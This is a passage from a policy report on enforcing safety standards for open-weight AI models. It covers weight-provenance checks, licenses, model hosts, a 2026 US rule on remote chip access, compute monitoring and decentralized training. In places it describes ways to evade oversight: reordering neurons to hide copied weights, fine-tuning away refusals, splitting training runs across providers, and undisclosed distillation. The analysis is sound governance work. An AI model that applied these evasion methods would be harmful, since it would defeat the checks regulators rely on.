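A configuration file is a short text file that comes with the weights. It describes the model's architecture, such as how many layers the network has and how they fit together, and the software that runs the model needs this information. If a developer removes or changes the wrong entry, the model may not load, so these files often still contain a clue to the original model that the publicity leaves out.

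Under the one-third rule, Rakuten would probably have no obligations as a provider in Europe. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active for each, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To become responsible for the modified model, Rakuten would have had to use more than a third of that, 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the equivalent of training on about 4.9 trillion more tokens. Under section 1651, the Pentagon would have to treat Rakuten's model like DeepSeek's own regardless of how much compute Rakuten used, even though a company in an allied country made it with that country's public money.

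Rakuten's case was easy because anyone could download the model's files, which still contained the evidence. If Rakuten had offered the model only through an app, outsiders would have seen just its answers.

### Proving where a model came from

A cryptographic signature is good evidence that a model is an exact copy, but any fine-tuning invalidates it, and the modifier's new signature does not identify the parent model. If each modifier signed a statement naming the previous version, a buyer could trace the model back to the original. But a modifier who wanted to hide the parent model could leave the statement out.

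Metadata, such as a configuration file or a "base model" field on a download page, is easy to read but also easy to forge. It can mislead even when it is accurate. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses the architecture of DeepSeek V3, but Moonshot trained its own weights. A configuration file that names DeepSeek's architecture is therefore a reason to look closer, but it does not prove that the weights were copied.

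Comparing the weights gives much stronger evidence. Training starts from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models have almost no correlation, even if the architecture is identical. Across a million pairs of unrelated weights, chance typically produces a correlation of around 0.001. The correlation between a model and its fine-tuned copy is usually close to 1, because fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly. Compression hardly changes the result, and a merged model's weights resemble those of each model it was made from.

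Someone who copies a model can hide the similarity between its weights and the original's by reordering the neurons within a layer and adjusting the next layer to match. The model will still give exactly the same answers, but a simple comparison of the weights will find no similarity. Investigators can look for patterns that survive reordering, but very long further training will weaken those too. They also need both models' weights, and because comparing them cannot show which model came first, they need release dates or training records as well.

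Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, because the student has none of the teacher's weights. Investigators can look only for similar style, shared mistakes and, occasionally, a student that gives its teacher's name as its own. Each has an innocent explanation, since ordinary web pages now contain a lot of text from popular chatbots. The best evidence usually comes from the company that runs the teacher. According to Yeni Şafak, the House committees that investigated Chinese models reported that federal investigators had found Chinese developers collecting American models' answers through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. Only a company that runs its own model can notice such accounts. If the student's developer runs an open-weight teacher on its own machines, no outsider has any logs. Section 1651 would therefore be hardest to enforce against a careful company that distilled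 a Chinese open-weight model and did not disclose it.

### Licenses as a way to pass standards on

A license seems a natural way to attach a standard to a model, because the two are distributed together. A developer could forbid dangerous uses and require anyone who modifies the model to repeat a safety test and pass on the same terms. European law allows some of this. The European Commission accepts that a license can restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety and still count as open source, if the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate. It also accepts terms that require people to share modified versions under the same license.

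Enforcing such terms depends heavily on whether copyright protects the weights, which lawyers at the Linux Foundation and elsewhere doubt. Suppose a developer publishes a model under a license with a safety clause. A student accepts the license, fine-tunes the model and uploads the result without the clause, and a company downloads the student's version. If copyright covers the weights, the developer can act against both, because copyright binds everyone who copies a work. If copyright does not cover them, the license may still be a contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The developer could sue the student, who probably has no money, but would have little recourse against the company. The Commission describes open-source licensing as a use of copyright, so its exemption for open models depends on the same uncertain assumption.

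The Linux Foundation's newest license, OpenMDW 1.1, deals with the uncertainty by granting every right that might exist in a model, including patent, database and trade-secret rights. This reassures people who want to use the model but does little for a developer who wants to restrict them. According to TechTarget, the license requires only attribution.

Developers are moving towards such permissive terms. Nvidia has replaced its custom license with OpenMDW. DeepSeek restricted the use of its early models but released more recent ones under the MIT license, which requires little more than keeping the license notice. Companies' lawyers dislike unusual licenses because they have to review each one separately and the restrictions are hard to interpret. A developer who added a safety clause could lose users to a rival without one.

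Even a valid license clause needs somebody to enforce it. Normally only the licensor can sue under the license, not a regulator or an injured user, and a company that gives its model away has little to gain from suing strangers in other countries. Winning might stop one company from using the model, but it would not get the missing safety test done.

Licenses work better when a law gives them an effect. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer outside the EU can exclude the EU market in clear terms. Meta's Llama license, for example, includes geographic restrictions. If another company then builds the excluded model into a system and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider, even if it has not changed any of the weights. It may then take on all the duties that the one-third rule would have spared it.

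Legislators could use the same method for derived models by requiring anyone who republishes one to name its parent and keep the parent's safety documents with it. A regulator could enforce this requirement even if copyright does not protect weights, and without relying on a developer such as Meta or DeepSeek to sue. An anonymous uploader could still ignore the requirement as easily as uploaders ignore licenses now.

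## How far can model hosts, cloud companies and chip suppliers enforce standards?

An anonymous uploader can ignore a law but still needs a website to host the model file, and whoever trained the original model needed chips. The companies that supply hosting and chips have addresses, staff and money to lose, so a state can make them refuse to serve a project it could never fine. Refusal works only if the project can't find another supplier, which is often the case for a large training run but rarely for hosting a file.

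### Model and code hosts

Hugging Face, the largest model host, has more than 3 million models and 18 million users (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The company can open any public file on its site, read the description, and see who uploaded it and how often people download it. It normally learns nothing about what people do with the copies they download. It could learn much more from Spaces, its service for running models in the cloud, because users' requests pass through its systems there.

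A host can delete a model, block downloads, make people apply for access or close the uploader's account. In 2019 GitHub, the main host for program code, removed copies of DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photographs. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a message board notorious for racism. Copies of both kept circulating elsewhere. The hosts acted because of what these tools were for or what they produced. Under a frontier standard, hosts would instead be asked to act on the results of a test for dangerous capabilities.

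Hosts already find it hard to moderate models. Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), which examines incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and the image-model site Civitai, explains that a model can contain illegal content and is also an open-ended tool. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but cannot tell from a model file how people intend to use the model. For example, an image model that draws landscapes may also be able to generate fake nude images of a classmate.

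Some uploaders make the purpose of their tools obvious. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes one user who offered more than a dozen small add-ons for making fake nude images of prominent political figures, including members of Congress. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. The company had removed some similar tools after press investigations in 2025, but most of the accounts behind them still seemed to exist. The new add-ons' filenames showed that they were meant for a model used mainly for pornography, so a simple search could have flagged them.

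The nonprofit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing Spaces (apps hosted on Hugging Face) as of June 2026, and seven undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture on request. It then set up a decoy Space that produced no images. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the decoy received 1,081 submissions within a week, 73 percent of them sexual, and that only 3 percent of the Spaces in the audit checked their output. Hugging Face has a clear rule on this but seems to enforce it mostly after outsiders complain.

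A standard for frontier models might be easier to enforce, because it would cover far fewer models. A host cannot examine 3 million models closely, but it can sort them by file size and ask the publishers of the largest for a certificate. Altered copies would remain a problem, since they outnumber the originals and often have new names.

Hosts have few legal duties so far. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to deal with reports of illegal content but not to monitor everything. According to Transformer, Britain and the United States ban sharing sexual images of people without their consent, but neither had an explicit ban in force on distributing tools for making them, though Britain had passed one that was awaiting implementation. None of these laws requires a host to check whether a frontier model has passed a safety test.

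Projects that lose one host usually find another. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, and users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media. Chinese developers can also use ModelScope, Alibaba's host, and anyone can use a file-sharing network. A host's refusal still makes a project harder to find and less convenient to use, which matters to a company that wants customers but hardly at all to a group that only wants the file to stay available.

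### Companies that run open models as a service

The largest open models are too big for most people to run themselves. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at 4 bits per weight, so it needs at least 13 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, just to hold the weights. Those chips cost around $400,000 at 2025 prices. Most users therefore pay a company, often called an inference provider, to run the model for them.

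A company that hosts an open-weight model is much easier to regulate than the model's author, because it handles every request, knows who pays, can filter answers and can stop serving the model immediately. It also earns revenue in its customers' countries. A state could require hosts to keep records of serious incidents and to stop running any model that regulators had recalled. A recall would not delete existing copies, but it would take the model away from everyone without enough chips to run it, which is about as close as regulators can get to withdrawing an open-weight model.

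The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois put their duties on developers, so a company that only runs someone else's model has few duties under them. Users it refuses can try a foreign provider, run the model themselves on rented chips, or use a smaller model at home. Some of them will have good reasons, as Hugging Face's security team had in July, and a rule requiring identical filters on every provider would have to accommodate such defenders.

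### The rented-compute rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, released an interim rule titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It took effect three days later. The rule aims to restrict access by China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and it sets no safety standard for any model. According to text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the restrictions are meant to undermine the use of American chips by companies from those countries "to train advanced SI models" (SI, or "Super Intelligence", means AI).

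BIS confirmed in June that advanced chips destined for Chinese companies needed a license wherever they were shipped (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). But Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on chips that someone else owned in, say, Malaysia.

The new rule measures rented power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers:

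1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP

A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center abroad that gives companies from the restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts this at 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 758 H100s, and the US broadcaster VOA puts it at about 330 advanced chips.

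At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A company that rented exactly that much and trained at half that speed would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten months and California's 10²⁶ in more than eight years. It could not easily double its allowance by using two sites, because the rule counts linked data centers together. If one site rents 200 B200s to a Chinese company and a linked site rents it 200 more, the total is 14.4 million TPP, over the limit.

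The rule relies on customer checks. A chip supplier must get information from the data center about how it screens its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. The checks also cover customers who train models for restricted companies or provide models to them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An inference provider in Singapore with a large Chinese client could therefore bring its data center under the rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centers' existing contracts may not entitle them to the information they now need.

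A data center that starts serving restricted companies above the limit needs authorization even if its chips arrived years ago, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS thinks buyers in these countries are more likely to pass chips on. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

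The new limit does not cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. BIS may also have exceeded its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House passed that bill in January, but it has not become law.

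The rule also repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting model weights that BIS never enforced.

### Could the same checks serve a safety standard?

A standards regime could reuse much of this, since it would also need data centers to identify their customers, count linked sites together and notice when a customer's use changes. BIS can also put pressure on other governments. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or further license requirements, which resemble the trade penalties that Trager and his co-authors propose. Malaysia responded to the rule faster than governments respond to most international standards. It told its data centers to comply within two days of the rule's release, as reported in CNA's *Malaysia says data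 centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

The test would have to change for a safety regime, though. Renting 800 H100s to Moonshot in a foreign data center requires a license even if the model is harmless, while renting 8,000 to a German company for its own use requires none under the new limit, no matter how dangerous the model is. Under a safety regime, the data center would check whether the customer had a license for the training run. Looking up a license would be easier than tracing a customer's ownership through several holding companies. But no public body issues such licenses yet, and a volunteer project, which has no headquarters or parent company, would need a named person to apply for one.

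China is the larger obstacle. Trager and his co-authors want access to chips to depend on meeting the standard, but under the American rule, a Chinese company would face the same limit even if it passed every safety test. VOA reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". Companies that are refused access also have more reason to buy Chinese chips, and each one that switches makes the next American refusal less effective. The rule shows that chip controls can reach deep into the cloud business, but using them against one country makes it harder to present them later as neutral enforcement of a shared standard.

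### What a data center can tell about the work

Ownership records do not show what a customer is training. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 technical methods for monitoring, verification and enforcement. The table gives the April 2026 ratings for the monitoring methods.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and network records | How many chips a customer used, for how long and how they were connected | Usable now | Covers one provider at a time |
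| Workload classification | Whether the chips are training AI | Usable now with cooperative customers | Nobody has systematically tested it against disguised workloads |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting and for what stated purpose | Near-term | A customer can split the work among providers |
| Power monitoring | Large, steady computing loads | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot distinguish training from, say, climate simulation |
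| Metering on the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | Needs research | No working prototype |

Software that classifies workloads has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. That is encouraging for monitoring ordinary customers, but a developer trying to avoid a license would behave differently. No method in the table can determine whether a model is safe, so a data center operator can at most notice a large run and ask for its license.

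On-chip metering would help most with an agreement between rivals, since the count would not depend on the honesty of the data center's operator. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to spread widely. Even if work had begun in April 2026, wide use would come between late 2031 and 2034. By then, chip manufacturing may be less concentrated in a few allied countries, and Ansari warns that time to introduce such controls is running out.

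### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record who holds each advanced chip and where. It would need only serial numbers and a database, but no worldwide registry exists. The monthly reports under the American rule provide some of this information for the five countries, including the parties, destination, product and quantity. The required details do not include serial numbers, so an inspector could not use them to trace a particular chip through a resale. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could then compare the two figures, since a site that reports 1,000 chips but draws only enough power for 100 has probably sent some elsewhere.

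Location verification would check whether a chip is where its owner claims. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore gets the reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometers. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look farther away. The owner would have to extract the key or get another device to reply with it to fake a nearer location.

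The basic method for checking a chip's location is close to practical use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location checks compulsory for exported chips. The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2026), opposes it as a mandate for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". SIA is not neutral, because its members would bear the cost, but the success of a voluntary tool with honest customers does not prove that it would stop smugglers.

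Location checks are useful against chip smuggling, but they don't prevent remote rental. A team in Shanghai can use a chip over the internet while it sits in the Malaysian data center listed in its papers.

### From the training run to the private copy

A gatekeeper's power over a model shrinks as the model gets older. Training one the size of Apertus 70B takes about 2,000 H100s running at half speed for ten weeks. Few companies can supply that many chips in one place, and each will notice a customer who asks for them. (Splitting the run among scattered machines makes it harder to notice.)

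Once published, the model is a 140-gigabyte file. Any host can refuse to carry it, but it stays available as long as one host somewhere accepts it. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, which can remove its refusals of harmful requests, takes the equivalent of about a day on one H100, and no cloud company will investigate a rental of less than $100. After compression to 35 gigabytes, the altered copy can run on a well-equipped workstation, where model hosts, cloud companies and chip suppliers do not see it.

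A standard that depends on gatekeepers therefore has to set its conditions before the training run starts. A data center could, for example, require a developer to agree to tests before release and refuse to sell it more computing time if it published without them. That threat should work on a company that expects to train another model next year. It is weaker against a group that needs the chips only once, unless the data center keeps the finished weights on its own machines until the tests are done.

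### Gatekeepers as private regulators

Rules enforced by refusing service can also stop projects that have done nothing wrong. Suppose a customer would bring a data center $50,000 in profit, and serving a forbidden customer would cost it $5 million in penalties. The data center would be better off turning away anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of being forbidden, which could mean losing 99 lawful customers to avoid one unlawful one. An open-source project with a few contributors in Shanghai might well be turned away. Vague rules make this worse. WilmerHale notes that the American rule requires existing data centers to get a license if they provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies, but doesn't specifically define the word for that purpose. Model hosts tend to be too lenient instead, because they risk little by leaving a harmful model online.

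The power to refuse is also becoming more concentrated. In September 2026 Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. The promise is useful, but Huang resigned in November and later managers could abandon it. Nvidia also profits when people run open models, so it has a reason to be lenient with popular ones. Competition authorities could make the promise a binding condition of the purchase.

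Several safeguards would limit arbitrary refusals. Gorwa and Veale want hosts to act as a careful, fair and proportionate point of access for regulators. The Digital Services Act already requires hosts in the EU to tell users why they removed something, and all but the smallest platforms must also offer an appeal. The chip rule gives no comparable right to customers turned away by a data center. A standards regime could create one, have a public body decide disputed cases, and protect gatekeepers from penalties if they made the required checks in good faith. Without that protection, an appeal would achieve little, because data center operators would still fear being penalized for accepting a customer.

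A cloud company that inspects its customers' work may see medical records or trade secrets. Ansari describes a proposal under which providers would count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold, without opening the customer's data or code. A lawful project that every commercial provider refuses out of caution could still turn to a public computing center, like the Swiss one that helped train Apertus, if governments gave such centers enough capacity and required them to consider outside projects.

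## Do the rules still work when training is spread across many sites?

Gatekeepers have the most power over a developer who needs thousands of chips in one place. Newer training methods let developers spread the work across many sites linked by ordinary internet connections. Laws that count the total operations used to train a model still apply wherever the chips are, but rules that depend on noticing one large site are less reliable. So far, projects that pool outsiders' computers have stayed well below the thresholds for the strictest duties, and the best-known ones have all had a company that a regulator could contact.

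### How distant computers train one model

In ordinary training, many chips each process part of the data and combine their results before any takes the next step. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Data centers have high-speed links for these exchanges. Over the internet, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for one another.

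Low-communication methods let each site work alone for longer. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for, say, 100 steps.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved and sends that change to the others.
4. The sites average the changes, apply the average to the copy they all started from, and begin again.

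Traffic falls roughly in proportion to the number of training steps between exchanges, so sites that exchange data every 100 steps send about a hundredth as much as sites that exchange it every step. They can also compress what they send.

For a model with 10 billion parameters, the size of Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, one full set of changes is 40 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter. INTELLECT-1's sites needed about 38 minutes to compute 100 steps. The table shows how much one site would have to send for those 100 steps, and how long that would take at 100 megabits per second.

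| What the site sends | Data | Sending time |
|---|---|---|
| All changes, after every step | 4,000 GB | 3.7 days |
| All changes, once | 40 GB | 53 minutes |
| All changes, once, at 8 bits each | 10 GB | 13 minutes |
| Only the largest changes, once, heavily compressed | 0.27 GB | 22 seconds |

INTELLECT-1 sent all its changes at 8 bits each. The heavier compression comes from a newer method called SparseLoCo, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used for a model seven times as large. Out of every 4,096 changes, a site sends only the 64 largest, or one in 64. It spends 2 bits on the value of each and 12 bits on its position, so it sends 14 bits where it would otherwise send 64 × 32:

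(64 × 32) ÷ 14 ≈ 146

The site therefore sends about 146 times less data. It saves most of what it left out and adds it to the next round, so small changes arrive late but are not lost.

Spreading training across sites makes it less efficient, because the copies of the model drift in different directions and their average is not quite as good as a model trained in one place. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If that pattern held up to 10,000 sites, a project would need about six times as much compute as a data center to train an equally good model.

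Each of these sites also needs enough memory for the entire model, which rules out home computers for large models. The startup Pluralis Research avoids this by splitting the model among contributors. Each contributor holds a few layers, receives the results of the layers before and passes its own results on. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues calculate in *Agora* (2026) that splitting a model this way gets easier as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between contributors but quadruples the computing each one does between transfers. Toth and Oprisa, in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), also give each part of the model its own training goal, so that a computer can train one part without waiting for the rest. They have tried this only on very small models, with a coordinator averaging the results.

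### What public projects have trained

The compute figures below are approximations, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizer | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Pluralis Research |
| Published results | 2024 | 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
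| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Who could join | Approved contributors | Approved contributors | Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips | Anyone with a suitable graphics card and connection |
| Main check on contributors | Approval in advance | Approval in advance | Software scored their work | A company server checked their software |
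| Who paid | A startup and its contributors | A startup and its contributors | A cryptocurrency network | A startup and its contributors |

Covenant-72B is the most important of these runs because it was much larger than the earlier ones and did not select its contributors. In each round, contributors trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model. The organizers accepted at most 20 contributions per round, and 17 on average. At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run. Contributors still had to buy or rent a server with eight B200s, which have about the power of 18 H100s. That many H100s would have cost more than half a million dollars in 2025.

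Since strangers could join, the organizers needed to catch those who sent junk to collect the reward. A program called a validator took a sample of contributions and tested whether the model predicted text better with each one than without it. It also compared how much each contribution improved predictions on the data assigned to its contributor and on other data. If it helped more on the other data, the contributor had probably copied someone else's work, and received a negative score. The organizers also scaled contributions so that no single one could dominate the average. These checks protect the model's quality, but they measure only how well it predicts text and cannot show whether it has become dangerous.

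The money came from Bittensor, a network that issues its own cryptocurrency, TAO. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* explains that the network pays TAO both to people who do AI work and to those who rate it. These payments give contributors a reason to keep expensive chips running for months, which volunteer projects usually lack.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67 percent. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers on almost twice as many tokens, scored 66 percent. INTELLECT-1 scored 33 percent. Consilience scored 24 percent, which is no better than guessing among four answers. That is rapid progress, but LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, and companies have since given away far better models.

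Nothing newer appears to have used more compute. Contributors to Pluralis-8B mostly used consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, 330 of their machines joined a total of 669 times and left 607 times, and the run was 63 percent as efficient as one on H100s in a data center. In late September, a Bittensor team announced that it had trained another model with 8 billion parameters for $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). A run that cheap is almost certainly far below every threshold.

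Some of the publicity is unreliable. 0G Labs (2026) disputes Covenant's record and says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, but a parameter count alone does not show how much training a model received. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) claims that Pluralis used "thousands" of graphics processors entirely outside corporate data centers, but Avraham and colleagues report 330 contributors' machines, and Pluralis ran the first and last parts of the model in the cloud.

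An open project can be large without being decentralized. The Marin project began training a model with 535 billion parameters in September 2026 and lets anyone follow the run live, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model uses 23 billion parameters for each of 18 trillion tokens, so training it takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. A foundation set up by Jensen and Lori Huang donated the computing, and a regulator would know whom to contact about the project.

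### Growth against fixed thresholds

Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the compute at which the EU's safety duties begin and less than a two-hundredth of California's threshold. But it exceeded the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, so whoever offers the model in the EU should have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because better software would not give them the chips they need, and it does not expect them to catch up this decade.

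Decentralized training could reach a fixed legal threshold without catching up to the frontier. A run with 20 times the compute of Covenant-72B would come close to the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold while remaining far behind the frontier. Epoch AI compares such projects with Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins. At its peak speed, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues warn that such totals don't translate directly into AI training, which is a different kind of work, but volunteers have assembled computing power on this scale before.

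Covenant's pace suggests how hard it would be to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. With 17 contributors per round, training on 1.1 trillion tokens takes about 5,500 rounds, or some 80 days. The same contributors would need more than four and a half years to reach that total. To get there sooner, a project would have to attract several times as many contributors and keep paying them.

For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect had more than 800 machines generate practice answers to improve an existing model, but it returned to centralized training for the larger INTELLECT-3.

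### Detection

Kryś and colleagues worry that these methods may make it harder for authorities to detect a training run, stop it or identify a responsible developer, and may spread powerful models to more people.

Detection is less of a problem when one company spreads training over its own sites. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could train one model across a dozen sites that together draw 10 gigawatts, though Epoch AI, which published it, expects companies to build bigger single sites first. One company would still know the total compute, employ the staff and control the weights, so the frontier laws would apply as usual.

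Public decentralized projects are also easy to find because they must advertise for contributors. Lidin and colleagues counted Covenant's participants from Bittensor's public blockchain, and Pluralis showed its training run on a live dashboard. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on developers' own figures for training compute. Outsiders can therefore check more about Covenant-72B than about most closed models.

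Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled developers who want to hide. The paper concluded that those with scattered hardware could cross existing thresholds at added cost, but that chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections would restore much of the oversight.

Whether a rule covers distributed training also depends on how it counts chips. The licensing plan by Trager and his co-authors requires a license only for data centers with more than about 1,000 specialized chips, so a typical Covenant contributor would not have needed one. The stricter treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would have covered every contributor, because eight B200s exceed its limit of 16 H100s and because it counts chips working on the same job as one cluster. Counting chips by job covers distributed training better than counting them by building, but someone has to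 find out which job the chips are working on.

### Shutdown

Today's decentralized projects can replace contributors who drop out but still depend on a few central services, so the "no off-switch" problem does not fully apply to them.

Covenant's contributors uploaded their changes to storage provided by the internet company Cloudflare, and the validator decided which changes to use. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts or the validator had stopped, the run would have halted until the organizers found a replacement. Pluralis kept even more control over its run. Every newcomer joined through a single program that the company operated, and only the company's own machines averaged the contributors' work, so the run depended on Pluralis even though individual contributors could leave without stopping it.

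The two designs differ in who can release the model after training. Every Covenant contributor had the full model throughout the run, and Covenant AI has published it under a permissive license, so nobody can withdraw it. Pluralis's contributors each held only one of seven parts, so none could publish the model alone. The company's machines saved copies of the parts, so it could presumably assemble them. Pluralis's design therefore allows someone to test the finished model before others have it, which is otherwise not possible in a decentralized project. A standard could reasonably favor this design for large runs.

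Pluralis wants to make it impossible for anyone to extract a model's complete weights, so that the network can charge for using it and share the income. Such a network could monitor requests, as a closed developer does. But if it had no operator, nobody could be ordered to monitor them, and outsiders still could not download the model to inspect it.

Running a model across many owners' machines is also becoming more practical. Toth and Oprisa ran a test network of 75.8 billion parameters on three computers connected over the public internet. Those computers had data-center chips, so a cloud company could still have refused to rent them. Running models this way could realistically remove a shutdown option, but it hasn't done so yet.

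### Which projects have no center?

None of the projects in the table is fully decentralized. Avraham and colleagues say that their 2026 run "was not decentralized" because it required Pluralis's machines. Full decentralization is still the aim, and Pluralis's *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle stands in the way.

Bittensor, which paid for Covenant-72B, looked more like a system without an owner than the others did, but a public dispute suggested that some people may have had considerable control over it. In April 2026, a month after publishing the model, Covenant AI left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a system that was supposed to belong to nobody. Three people hold the keys for network upgrades, and Dare alleged that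 Steeves in effect controlled all three. Dare also said Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's part of the network, which were the team's income, according to Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network*. Steeves responded with plans for new ownership rules but did not address the accusations.

Dare was a party to the dispute, so his account needs caution. But several of the people and organizations involved are identifiable without it:

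- Covenant AI designed the run, named its staff as authors of the paper and published the model.
- The Opentensor Foundation controls which computers may confirm transactions on Bittensor's blockchain, according to CVJ.CH.
- The three keyholders can approve changes to the network's software.
- Cloudflare stored the contributors' work.

A regulator could start with Covenant AI, which looks like an ordinary developer except that it used other people's chips. If Covenant AI had not existed, the foundation and the keyholders could probably have cut off the money, though they might have known little about the model. It is harder to say whether the law could also hold the contributors responsible.

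The name "permissionless" is therefore a poor guide to whether standards can reach a project, because it only describes who may join. A regulator needs to know who can change the software, stop the payments, choose the training data and publish the result. Regulators could require projects to disclose this before starting a large run, and most projects could do so in a page. A project in which nobody could do any of these things would be new, and would deserve more attention than its size alone suggests.

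### The spread of capability and the benefits

Decentralized training currently adds little to what the public can download. Someone who wants a capable model without a company's filters can get a far better one than Covenant-72B from Alibaba or Moonshot. The projects' marginal risk, the measure Kryś and colleagues recommend, is therefore small today. It would grow if the big publishers of open weights stopped releasing their best models, because decentralized projects would then be one of the few remaining sources of capable open models.

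They could also improve models that companies have already published. Kryś and colleagues note that further training after the main run suits scattered computers particularly well, since much of the work is generating and scoring answers, which separate computers can do independently. INTELLECT-2 is an example of this kind of training. A group could therefore produce a stronger model without training one from scratch, and a rule that covers only very large initial runs would not apply.

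The same paper describes several benefits. Collectively owned models could keep a few companies or governments from controlling a technology that everyone depends on. Decentralized training could also use private data that its owners refuse to hand over, such as conversations or readings from cars. Hospitals in several countries, for example, could train a diagnostic model together while keeping their patient records on site. This could help countries cooperate when their laws forbid sending such data abroad. The models might also suit local conditions better.

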